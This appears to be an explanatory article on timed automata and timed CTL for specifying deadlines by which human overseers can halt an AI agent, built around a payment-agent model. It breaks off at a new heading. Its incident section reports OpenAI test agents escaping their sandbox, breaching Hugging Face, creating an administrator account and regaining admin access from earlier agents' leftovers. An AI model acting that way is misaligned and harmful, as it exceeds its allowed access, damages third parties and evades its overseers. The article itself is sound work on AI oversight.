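# Real-time temporal logics for bounding how soon human intervention can take effect

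## Timed automata, temporal logic and the example used throughout

Real-time temporal logics are formal languages for stating when things may or must happen in a system, measured in seconds or another unit. Older temporal logics state only the order of events. Engineers use real-time logics with model checkers, programs that examine every behaviour of a formal model, to establish, for example, that a controller reacts within a time limit. The same languages can express the requirement that a person can end an AI system's effects on the world within a stated time after the system starts doing something it should not.

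Without a time limit, "Shutdown always remains possible" is true of a system that stops two seconds after someone presses the button and also of one that takes a week. André (2024) makes the same point in *Formal verification*, a lecture course on timed systems, with the example of an airbag that "always eventually inflates after a crash", which stays true if it inflates ten seconds late.

### States, paths and computation tree logic

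A state-transition model represents a system as a set of states with arrows between them. A coarse model of an AI agent that makes payments could have four states: Normal, Misbehaving, Alarm and Halted. From Normal, the agent either continues to behave normally (an arrow from Normal back to itself) or starts to misbehave. From Misbehaving, either another bad payment goes out unnoticed and the model stays in Misbehaving, or a monitor detects the problem and the model moves to Alarm. From Alarm, either one more payment goes out while the person on duty is still thinking and the model stays in Alarm, or that person stops the agent and the model moves to Halted. The only arrow from Halted leads back to itself.

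The standard definition requires that last arrow. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) defines a structure as a finite set of states, a transition relation in which every state has at least one successor, and a labelling that lists the basic facts that hold in each state. Since every state has a successor, every path through the model is infinite. Drawing all the paths from one starting state, and splitting at each choice, gives the computation tree, in which each branch is one complete future of the system.

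Computation tree logic (CTL) is a language for statements about that tree. Its operators have two letters. The first is A, for all paths, or E, for at least one path. The second is usually F, for some moment on the path, or G, for every moment on it. Three combinations do most of the work in specifying a shutdown:

- EF p: on at least one path from the current state, p holds sooner or later. In other words, p is possible.
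- AF p: on every path from the current state, p holds sooner or later, so p is inevitable.
- AG p: p holds at every state on every path from the current state.

EF and AF are defined using a more basic operator, "until". For example, AF p is short for A[true U p], which means that on every path the trivial condition "true" holds until p does. The timed logics add time bounds to these same operators.

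Nesting the operators gives the shutdown requirement. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) use the formula AG EF start for a system that someone can always restart. Replacing "start" with "halted" gives AG EF halted, which holds when, from every state the system can reach, at least one path leads to a halt. This formula needs a branching logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the main alternative, a formula describes a single path and a system satisfies it if every path does, so LTL cannot state that some other path remains open.

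The four-state model satisfies AG EF halted, because the route through Alarm to Halted is available from every state. But the tree also contains a path that loops in Misbehaving forever, so the agent may never halt. The model therefore doesn't satisfy the stronger formula AG(misbehaving → AF halted), which means "whenever the agent misbehaves, a halt is inevitable".

A modeller can try to fix this with a fairness condition, which restricts the analysis to paths on which some chosen condition holds infinitely often. Suppose the condition is that the system is in Normal or Halted. This rules out looping forever in Misbehaving or Alarm, and on the remaining paths a halt is inevitable once the agent has misbehaved. But the fairness condition still allows any finite number of loops, so the halt may come after ten payments or ten million, and the damage has no upper limit.

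### Model checking

Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive check of whether every behaviour of a formal model satisfies a stated property. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. Before that, people mostly verified programs by writing proofs by hand, which was tedious even for small programs and impractical for large ones.

The algorithm that Clarke and colleagues published in 1986 labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the shortest parts. To check AG EF halted on the four-state model, it first marks the states where "halted" is true, which is only Halted. It then follows the arrows backwards and marks every state with an arrow to a marked one. This adds Alarm, then Misbehaving, then Normal. EF halted holds in exactly the marked states, and since all four are marked, AG EF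 halted holds too. For AF the algorithm searches forwards, and a cycle on which "halted" never becomes true refutes the claim. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula times the total number of states and arrows.

When a property fails, most model checkers print a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the property. For AG(misbehaving → AF halted), it would be the run that enters Misbehaving and stays there. Clarke remarks in the 2009 lecture that some people use model checking just for this feature. It is useful for a shutdown procedure because an engineer can read the steps by which the stop fails, then either fix the fault or dismiss the run as unrealistic.

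### Adding clocks

One could try to recover time by counting arrows and letting each be worth a second. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, discuss this option and prefer another for physical processes, because the modeller has to choose the size of the tick in advance and that choice limits the model's accuracy. In their theory events happen at any real-valued time, and the finite-state machine has clocks to measure the gaps between them. In the form that model checkers now use, a timed automaton consists of:

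- a finite set of locations, which are its discrete states, one of them the initial location;
- a finite set of clocks, real-valued variables that start at 0 and all advance at the same rate;
- a set of edges between locations, each with an action, a guard (a clock condition that must hold for the automaton to take the edge) and a set of clocks that return to 0 when it does;
- for each location an invariant, a clock condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there.

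The clocks need not correspond to any device in the real system. Alur and Dill compare them to stopwatches that one can start and check independently, all driven by the same underlying clock. Guards and invariants may compare a clock with a constant, as in "x is at most 5", but may not add clock values together. Allowing such sums would make the central questions about timed automata undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could answer them in every case.

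Alur and Dill's own definition has no invariants. It relies on an acceptance condition that admits only certain infinite runs, such as those that visit a given location infinitely often. Invariants, which matter a great deal for deadlines, come from 1992 work by Henzinger and colleagues, according to the lecture slide *Timed Safety Automata = Timed Automata + Invariants*.

A state of a timed automaton is a location together with a value for every clock. Behrmann, David and Larsen (2004), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal*, an introduction to the model checker UPPAAL, define two kinds of step between states:

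- In a delay step of length d, the location stays the same and every clock increases by d. The step is legal only if the location's invariant holds throughout the delay.
- In an action step, the automaton takes an edge whose guard holds at the current clock values. The clocks that the edge resets go to 0, the others keep their values, and the result must satisfy the invariant of the new location.

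Action steps take no time. Time passes only while the automaton is in a location, so an activity that lasts three seconds must have its own location.

André illustrates the steps with a coffee machine that has two clocks, x and y. The first press of the button resets both. Each further press adds sugar and resets only x, and a guard x ≥ 1 keeps presses at least one time unit apart. The cup drops when y = 5 and the coffee comes when y = 8. In one run the customer presses, waits 1.5, presses again and waits 2.7, so x is 2.7 and y is 4.2. A third press resets x to 0 and leaves y at 4.2, and the cup drops after a further delay of 0.8. A single clock would not be enough, because resetting it at each press would lose the time elapsed since the first press.

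Guards and invariants are easy to confuse, but a guard alone cannot enforce a deadline. Behrmann and colleagues show this on an automaton with one location and one loop that resets a clock x. With the guard x ≥ 2 and no invariant, the automaton may take the loop at any time from 2 onwards, even when x reaches 30,000, or never take it. Adding the invariant x ≤ 3 forces it to take the loop at some moment between 2 and 3. If the modeller instead drops the invariant and writes the upper limit into the guard, as 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, the automaton may take the loop in that window or let the window pass, after which the loop is permanently disabled and the automaton is stuck. Applied to a human operator, a guard of "between 20 and 90 seconds" describes someone who responds in that interval or not at all. Adding an invariant makes the response certain within the model, but whether real operators are that dependable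 is an empirical question.

Real systems have several parts, so modellers write one automaton for each and run them as a network. Two automata synchronise on a channel c when one takes an edge marked c! (send) and the other takes an edge marked c? (receive) at the same instant. If either is not ready, neither can take its edge. All clocks in the network advance together, and a delay is legal only if it breaks no automaton's invariant.

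### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar arrangement for making advanced AI safe. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification, written in terms of that model, sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In a shutdown requirement, the deadline "halted within t seconds" belongs to the specification, because it expresses what people are willing to tolerate. The times needed to detect, decide and revoke belong to the world model, because they are factual claims that someone can measure and find wrong. Tightening the deadline does not shorten these times, so it can only turn a true property into a false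 one. The human is the hardest part to model, and for this Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism. The model allows a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and the verifier has to check the specification against each of them. A timed automaton does this when it lets a person respond at any moment between two limits.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59m, according to the programme page, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical advisor. Ammann (2026), the programme's director, explains in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that frontier AI advanced faster than the original plan assumed, and that £18m once meant for fine-tuning machine-learning models has gone to tools for modelling and proof. The programme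 originally also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international consensus on that less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is backing eight projects with £22m. The plan still expresses specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims.

### An AI agent with access to a payment system

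Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments on its behalf. A monitor watches the agent, and a person on duty can stop the agent. The latencies are as follows.

- The agent starts a payment action every 2 s.
- The monitor polls every 10 s. A poll that finds misbehaviour raises an alarm 0 to 5 s later.
- The person on duty issues a stop 20 to 90 s after the alarm.
- The stop service revokes the agent's credentials 1 to 5 s after the command.
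- A payment that the system has already accepted completes 0 to 8 s after that.

Five automata, with one clock each, are enough to model this. The table gives the locations in which time matters.

| Automaton | Clock | Location | Invariant | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | a | Normal or Misbehaving | a ≤ 2 | when a = 2: pay!, reset a, stay |
| Monitor | m | Watching | m ≤ 10 | when m = 10: poll, reset m |
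| Monitor | m | Raising | m ≤ 5 | at any moment: alarm! |
| Person | h | Deciding | h ≤ 90 | once h ≥ 20: stop! |
| Stop service | s | Revoking | s ≤ 5 | once s ≥ 1: revoke! |
| Payment system | p | Settling | p ≤ 8 | at any moment: go to Halted |

The agent begins in Normal. An edge without a guard leads to Misbehaving, so the misbehaviour can begin at any moment, or never. That edge resets no clocks, and the agent sends one request every 2 s both before and after taking it. The invariant a ≤ 2 and the guard a = 2 together make the requests periodic; Alur and Dill use a similar one-clock loop for an event that recurs every 3 time units.

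The monitor uses the same technique for its polls. If a poll finds the agent in Normal, the monitor keeps watching. If it finds the agent in Misbehaving, the monitor enters Raising. The poll has just reset m, so the same clock can measure the 0 to 5 s until the alarm. The model optimistically assumes that a poll always detects ongoing misbehaviour.

The person waits in an idle location until the alarm arrives on the channel, then resets h and starts deciding. The stop service handles the stop command the same way, using its clock s. The monitor, the person and the stop service each stay in a final location after sending their signals. These locations have no invariant, so they don't stop time from passing.

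The payment system starts in location Open, where it accepts every request. When the revocation arrives, it resets p and moves to Settling, where payments accepted earlier may still complete. It then moves to Halted, where no further effect of the agent's actions can reach the world. The agent is not notified that its credentials are gone, and its invariant still requires a request every 2 s. The payment system therefore also needs receiving edges for pay in Settling and Halted to represent refused requests. These edges are easy to omit, but without them the agent would have no partner to synchronise with, and time in the model would stop.

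In one run of the network, the agent starts to misbehave at 3.1 s and sends its first bad request at 4 s. The monitor polls at 10 s, finds the misbehaviour and raises the alarm at 13.5 s. At that moment a is 1.5, because the agent sent its latest request at 12 s, while m is 3.5 and h is 0. The person takes 40 s and issues the stop at 53.5 s, and the stop service revokes the credentials at 55.5 s. The request sent at 54 s is accepted because it arrives before the revocation, but the one sent at 56 s is refused. The last accepted payment completes at 59.5 s, and the payment system enters Halted.

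The model contains a different run for every real number in each of those intervals, and a model checker has to account for all of these infinitely many runs. Alur and Dill's central result makes this possible. The same sequences of actions can follow from two states if both have the same location, the same whole-number part for each clock, the same ordering of the clocks' fractional parts, and the same clocks with a fractional part of zero. A clock's exact value no longer matters once it exceeds the largest constant that any condition compares it with. The infinitely many states therefore fall into finitely many classes, which a computer can search exhaustively.

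## When an intervention begins and when it has taken effect

A deadline limits the time between two events, so "shutdown within t" has no definite meaning until someone names both. In the run described above, the stop service revokes the credentials 2 s after the person's command. The last accepted payment completes 6 s after the command, 46 s after the alarm and 56.4 s after the misbehaviour began. Any of these four figures could be reported as the time it took to stop the agent.

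### The intervention chain

The intervention chain runs from the first misbehaviour, through detection, the human decision and the stop command, to the last effect of the agent's actions. Each step ends in an event that a log can record with its time. Three of these events are natural places to start the clock:

- Onset: the AI begins the behaviour that people ought to stop. In the example this is the edge from Normal to Misbehaving.
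- Alarm: the monitor alerts the person on duty.
- Stop command: that person orders the stop.

The clock can end at any of four events:

- Acknowledgement: the stop service confirms that it has received the command.
- Agent stopped: the agent's process has ended, or the agent has lost the access it needs in order to act. In the example it loses its access, while the process keeps running.
- Last effect: the last action that the agent set in motion has run its course. From then on the system is halted.
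- Safe state: the surroundings are also in a condition that people can leave as it is without further damage.

Adding up the steps gives the longest possible delays. In the worst case, the misbehaviour begins just after a poll, so 10 s pass before the next one. The alarm then takes 5 s, the person 90 s, the revocation 5 s and the last payment 8 s, for a total of 118 s. The table gives the maximum delay for each pair of events, assuming that the stop service acknowledges a command at once. It leaves out the safe state, which the example does not yet define.

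| Clock starts at | Command acknowledged | Credentials revoked | Last payment completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | 0 s | 5 s | 13 s |
| Alarm | 90 s | 95 s | 103 s |
| Onset | 105 s | 110 s | 118 s |

The vendor of the stop service can truthfully advertise that it "stops the agent within 5 s", even if an overseer who cares about bad payments truthfully reports that the company stops them "within two minutes" (118 s). The overseer's figure is 113 s longer because it includes 105 s before the vendor starts timing and 8 s after it finishes. If the vendor cut its delay from 5 s to 1 s, it could advertise a stop five times as fast, but the overseer's figure would fall only to 114 s.

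The starting event also determines which failures violate the deadline. A deadline that starts at the alarm requires only that if the alarm comes, the system halts within 103 s. If the monitor misses the misbehaviour, no alarm comes and this conditional remains true while the payments continue. A deadline that starts at the stop command is likewise satisfied if nobody gives the command. Only a deadline that starts at the onset of misbehaviour is violated in both cases, so the overall safety requirement should use that one. In a related warning, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in an August 2026 NCSC statement that it will not be enough to rely on detecting incidents after the fact.

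The model has an edge for onset, but in a real system investigators often have to reconstruct onset from logs, and they may disagree about which act was the first bad one. The shorter intervals are easier to measure and write into a contract because each covers a step that one party controls. They add up to the full chain only if each interval begins where the previous one ends. If the company logs the stop when someone presses the button and the vendor starts counting when the command reaches its server, neither figure includes the time in between.

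### Stopping the agent and stopping its effects

A Gulf News opinion article gives nearly the same example as the one here. An AI agent sends a payment instruction to another system, and stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction. Staff would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop.

The last-effect criterion requires a definition of when an effect happens. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) dates it to the commit point, after which the tool that performs the action can no longer revoke it on its own. If the payment system cannot cancel a request that it has accepted, the commit point is the acceptance, and the last one comes at most 5 s after the command. The example uses completion instead, because that is when the money arrives and the logs stop changing. Both choices are defensible, but they give 5 s and 13 s for the same system. If staff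 can still recall an accepted payment, they may be able to prevent damage during the final 8 s. Effects can also land after a stop in ordinary software, as Khan found in an audit of six widely used agent frameworks.

The NCSC addressed the difference in interim advice on AI agents, which it published as a blog post on 20 August 2026 and intends to replace with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its recommendation that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The agency adds that, besides ending the AI process, operators may need to restrict network access quickly and cut the link between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model.

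These measures have different end events:

- Ending the process prevents that copy of the agent from starting anything new. Another process with the same credentials can carry on.
- Restricting network access leaves the agent running, but its new requests no longer get out.
- Cutting the link to the model deprives the surrounding software of new decisions. The software may still carry out steps that it has already received.
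- Revoking credentials, as in the example, makes other systems refuse the agent's requests wherever they come from.

None of these external measures recalls a payment already under way. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, Perez (2026) explains why they work. A model only produces output, which becomes an action when a conventional program executes it. Operators can therefore block the action by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

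Stopping an agent that has several kinds of access means cutting off each one. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that strong AI systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. Suppose that operators start all the cuts at the moment of the command, that cutting channel i takes at most cᵢ seconds, and that actions already sent through it take at most another fᵢ seconds to finish. The longest time from the command to the last effect is then the largest of the sums cᵢ + fᵢ. For the payment channel, the sum is 5 + 8 = 13 s. If the agent could also send email, and it took 2 s to block the account and up to another 60 s for queued messages to go out, the longest time would rise to 62 s, even though the email account closes before the payment channel.

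Operators can measure these times by rehearsing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. The drill should include agents that work as a team. An acknowledgement from the stop service is not a substitute for the drill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly counts it as an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

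### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published the following month, gives enough dates to reconstruct the intervention chain. Times are in UTC.

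| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop the run |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
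| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the active test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs of the test and finds the link to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that all workloads using the family of research models involved have shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family |

The length of the delay before the response depends on which event counts as the onset. The response began 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July, about eight and a half days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face, more than eleven and a half days after the agents' first access to the internet, and more than three weeks after the activity behind the June alert.

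Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its systems by the time OpenAI began stopping runs. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face's security team and agents had detected and stopped the activity, and had begun containment before the two companies made contact. The attack was no longer affecting Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents were still running, and the alert of 19 July concerned new activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure. A definition of "halted" therefore has to state whose systems the effects must no longer reach.

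Hugging Face did not need to know who was behind the intrusion to block it. It could say that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The connection emerged on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and about nine days after the compromise began, when OpenAI's responders found stolen credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Until then, Hugging Face could defend itself but could not ask the agents' operator to stop them at the source. Attribution belongs in the intervention chain whenever the party that notices the harm cannot stop the agent. Turner reports that the NCSC's August advice encourages organisations to make their agents' activity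 easy for outsiders to trace, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing communications.

The end of the chain was just as hard to determine. Between the alert and the first stops on 19 July, agents gained wider access inside OpenAI's systems, and one of them created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping runs. Agents in a separate run that day had also regained administrator access using material left by earlier agents. An agent can therefore have effects after its own process has ended if another agent can use what it left behind. The extra model version found on 29 July also shows that a shutdown can be reported when it is incomplete.

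A deadline starting at the stop command would not have covered the June episode, because staff decided against a stop. OpenAI has since set time limits for the earlier steps. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff around the clock, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the activity surfaces. The limits do not cover the time from onset until the activity surfaces, or from the pause to the last effect. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

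### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and was available to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios article that Perez cites.

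Those 90 minutes ran from the order to the loss of access. The government's stated concern was a demonstrated way to bypass the model's safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow and already known, so any risk it posed began before the order. Withdrawing the model also did nothing about text and code that users had already obtained from it. A 90-minute limit on taking a service offline therefore does not limit exposure to a dangerous capability to 90 minutes.

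A stop can also meet its deadline and still be much broader than the order that prompted it. Here, the directive concerned foreign nationals, but the only stop available to Anthropic covered every user. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also looked for stops in a much larger record, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Its May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. A screening question removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

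In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 |

The result depends on which event is chosen as the end. Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and resumed its patrol once its path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez codes the incident as no stop. Microsoft's removal of its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts does count, because the harm was still going on. Counting later withdrawals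 as stops would give a figure lower than 80%.

Perez then asked whether someone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, a means of stopping the system was available and nobody used it. A vendor's promise to stop within a set number of seconds of a command would have held in all of these cases, because nobody gave a command. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Technology was the more common gap for agents that act over many steps with little supervision, missing in 30 of 35 cases.

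These counts are better evidence that stopping often fails than of how often it fails. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that averts harm seldom makes the news, so the 80% figure probably overstates the problem. The two models' labels matched for about 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but for only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the labels matched and changed five. The large share of legal gaps also depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The counts do not measure delay, so they cannot supply the latencies that a timed model needs.

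### When halting is itself harmful

So far the last effect has served as the natural end of the chain, but in some systems, several of which Perez describes, a sudden halt does damage of its own. An escalator that stops abruptly can injure the people on it. In a chemical process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Halting one train affects others across the network, so railway staff have to coordinate the stop. The June withdrawal had a similar drawback, because it took Mythos 5 away from cyber-defenders along with everyone else.

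The machinery standard IEC 60204-1, to which Perez refers, distinguishes three categories of stop. Category 0 immediately removes power from the moving parts. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then removes it. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Designers choose among them according to what the machine would do if it lost power mid-movement.

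The payment agent can face the same problem. Suppose it pays wages in two steps, moving money out of a reserve account and then paying the staff. If the revocation falls between the steps, the system reaches Halted on time, but the employees go unpaid and the money sits in the wrong account. A safe state would require that someone has completed or reversed every payroll run the agent began and has taken over the bills due that day. If staff need up to ten minutes for this after the last effect, the safe state comes at most 718 s after onset, or just under twelve minutes. The limit of 118 s on the agent's own effects still matters because it bounds the number of bad payments. The specification should therefore contain two deadlines, one for the agent's last effect and one for the safe state.

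Getting to a safe state also takes actions, such as closing valves in order or reversing a transfer. A requirement that nothing happen after the stop would forbid these actions, so the specification has to list the ones that belong to the shutdown procedure. If the agent keeps its credentials to carry them out, it can also keep misusing those credentials, and Perez concludes more generally that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. In the payroll case, the stop service would revoke the agent's credentials as before, and a person or a separate program with its own credentials would finish or reverse the run.

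## What timed CTL says by "shutdown reachable within t"

"Staff can halt the agent within 60 seconds of misbehaviour" could mean that a halt within that time is possible or that it is guaranteed. For the payment agent, it is possible but not guaranteed. Timed CTL (TCTL) adds time bounds to CTL's operators and has a different formula for each meaning.

### Syntax

TCTL dates from the conference paper *Model-checking for real-time systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill, 1990). The journal version, *Model-Checking in Dense Real-Time* (Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill, 1993), introduces the new operators with the example "possibly within 5 time units", or EF<5 in CTL notation.

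According to Harutunian's slides on the journal version, *Model-Checking in Dense Real-Time*, a TCTL formula takes one of these forms:

- a basic fact, such as "halted";
- ¬φ (not φ) or φ₁ ∧ φ₂ (both φ₁ and φ₂), where φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are themselves formulas;
- E[φ₁ U~c φ₂] or A[φ₁ U~c φ₂], the bounded "until", where ~ stands for <, ≤, =, ≥ or > and c is a whole number.

As in CTL, the remaining operators are abbreviations. EF≤t p is short for E[true U≤t p], and AF≤t p is short for A[true U≤t p]. AG≤t p means that p holds on every path throughout the next t time units, and is short for ¬EF≤t ¬p. The bound t must be a whole number, but a modeller who needs a bound of 2.5 s can measure all times in tenths of a second.

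TCTL drops CTL's "at the next step" operator because it uses dense time. Between any two moments there is another, so no moment comes immediately after another.

### Continuous computation trees

In CTL a path is a sequence of states, whereas in TCTL a path ρ gives a state for every non-negative real number. The present state is ρ(0), and ρ(12.7) is the state 12.7 s from now. Since a state of a timed automaton includes its clock values, the state keeps changing even while the location stays the same. The paths from one state form a continuous computation tree, which can branch at any instant. For example, while the person on duty is deciding, a path on which that person issues the stop branches off at every moment from 20 to 90 s after the alarm.

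Alur's doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Automatic Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), lists the conditions a collection of paths must satisfy to count as such a tree. The rest of any path, from any moment on, must also be in the collection. If two paths pass through the same state, the path that follows one up to that state and the other from there on must be in the collection too. The possible futures therefore depend only on the current state. In the model, a person who has been deciding for 40 s has the same options whether this is the first alarm of the shift or the thirtieth. If the number of earlier alarms affects how people respond, the modeller has to include it in the state.

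Time in a run must also grow without bound. Harutunian gives the example of an infinite series of steps at 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which never reaches time 2 and so is not a run. Without this rule, such a series could violate a deadline of 118 s without ever reaching 118 s.

The truth conditions for "until" are then as follows:

- E[φ₁ U~c φ₂] is true in a state s if, on at least one path from s, φ₂ holds at some time t′ with t′ ~ c, and φ₁ holds at every moment before t′.
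- A[φ₁ U~c φ₂] is true in s if the same applies to every path from s. The time t′ may differ from path to path.

The condition to the left of U must hold until the one on the right does. A[within_budget U≤118 halted] requires that every path reach a halt within 118 s and that losses stay within a budget until then. EF and AF have "true" on the left, so they don't restrict what happens before the halt.

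### Expanding EF≤t and AF≤t

Alur's thesis does not take the bounded operators as basic. It defines them from a quantifier, written "x.", which gives the current time the name x. The requirement that a halt follows misbehaviour within 118 s becomes:

AG x.(misbehaving → AF y.(halted ∧ y ≤ x + 118))

The formula means that whenever the agent is misbehaving, at a time x, every path reaches a moment when the system is halted, at a time y that is at most x + 118. The course notes *Model checking and timed CTL* call the operator that sets x to the current time "freeze", because it records one reading of a clock that keeps running. Unlike "for all x" and "there is an x", it allows only one value for x, so negating x.φ gives the same result as x.¬φ.

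One can also treat x as a clock that "x." resets to 0. It is a formula clock, which means that it belongs to the formula and that no edge of the automaton tests or resets it, so it measures the system without changing what the system can do. Alur proves that the two treatments agree. With a formula clock, the expansion of EF≤t halted takes two steps:

1. Write out the abbreviation: E[true U≤t halted].
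2. Replace the bound with a clock: x.E[true U (halted ∧ x ≤ t)].

The result means that if a stopwatch starts now, then on at least one path the system is halted at some moment when the stopwatch shows at most t. AF≤t halted expands to x.A[true U (halted ∧ x ≤ t)], which requires such a moment on every path.

Dense time complicates the until operator when its left-hand side is not simply "true". Suppose a system is active up to and including second 50 and halted at every later moment. It has no first halted moment, so every halted moment is preceded by others at which the system is no longer active. A[active U halted] is therefore false under the conditions above, although most people would call it true. Ábrahám's slides, *Hybrid Systems*, avoid the problem by requiring only that φ₁ or φ₂ hold at every earlier moment.

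Formula clocks can also measure one deadline across several steps. Suppose the label "alerted" becomes true when the person receives the alarm and stays true. Then

AG x.(misbehaving → AF(alerted ∧ AF(halted ∧ x ≤ 118)))

requires both an alert and a halt, with 118 s for the whole sequence. With bounded operators, the natural version gives each step its own allowance: AF≤15(alerted ∧ AF≤103 halted). A system that took up to 20 s to alert the person but never more than 98 s after that would meet the overall deadline and fail the version with separate allowances. Alur conjectured in 1991 that bounded operators cannot express everything that formula clocks can. Bouyer and Laroussinie, in *Model checking timed automata*, report that later work has proved this for dense time.

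### Possible within 31 seconds, inevitable within 118

Two formulas can claim to translate "shutdown within t of misbehaviour":

- Possibility: AG(misbehaving → EF≤t halted). Whenever the agent is misbehaving, at least one path leads to a halt within t.
- Inevitability: AG(misbehaving → AF≤t halted). Whenever the agent is misbehaving, every path leads to a halt within t.

Both formulas begin with AG, so they have to hold even in the least favourable misbehaving state. In the example, that state occurs just after a poll, 10 s before the next one. The table lists the shortest and longest times for each step. The longest times add up to the 118 s calculated earlier.

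| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next poll | 10 s | 10 s |
| Poll to alarm | 0 s | 5 s |
| Alarm to stop command | 20 s | 90 s |
| Command to revocation | 1 s | 5 s |
| Revocation to last effect | 0 s | 8 s |
| Total | 31 s | 118 s |

The possibility formula is therefore true for all t ≥ 31, and the inevitability formula for all t ≥ 118. At t = 60, a halt within the deadline is always possible but not guaranteed, because the person may take 90 s to respond.

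The wait for the poll is 10 s even in the "shortest" column because AG requires the formula to hold in every reachable state, including the one with a full polling interval ahead. EF covers only what happens after that state, so it cannot shorten the wait. The quickest halt takes only 21 s if the agent starts to misbehave just before a poll, but the threshold must cover the other states too. If m(s) is the shortest time from state s to a halt and M(s) is the longest, the two thresholds are the maxima of m(s) and M(s) over all reachable states in which the agent is misbehaving.

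The 31 s path requires the monitor to raise the alarm immediately, the person to decide as fast as the model allows, the revocation to take the minimum time, and no earlier payment to be left to complete. EF requires only that such a path exist, regardless of who or what makes the choices along it. EF≤31 halted is true even while the agent is behaving normally, because the agent could start to misbehave immediately and set off the chain that stops it. TCTL has no operator for expressing what the person can bring about regardless of what the other parts do.

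### If the person may ignore the alarm

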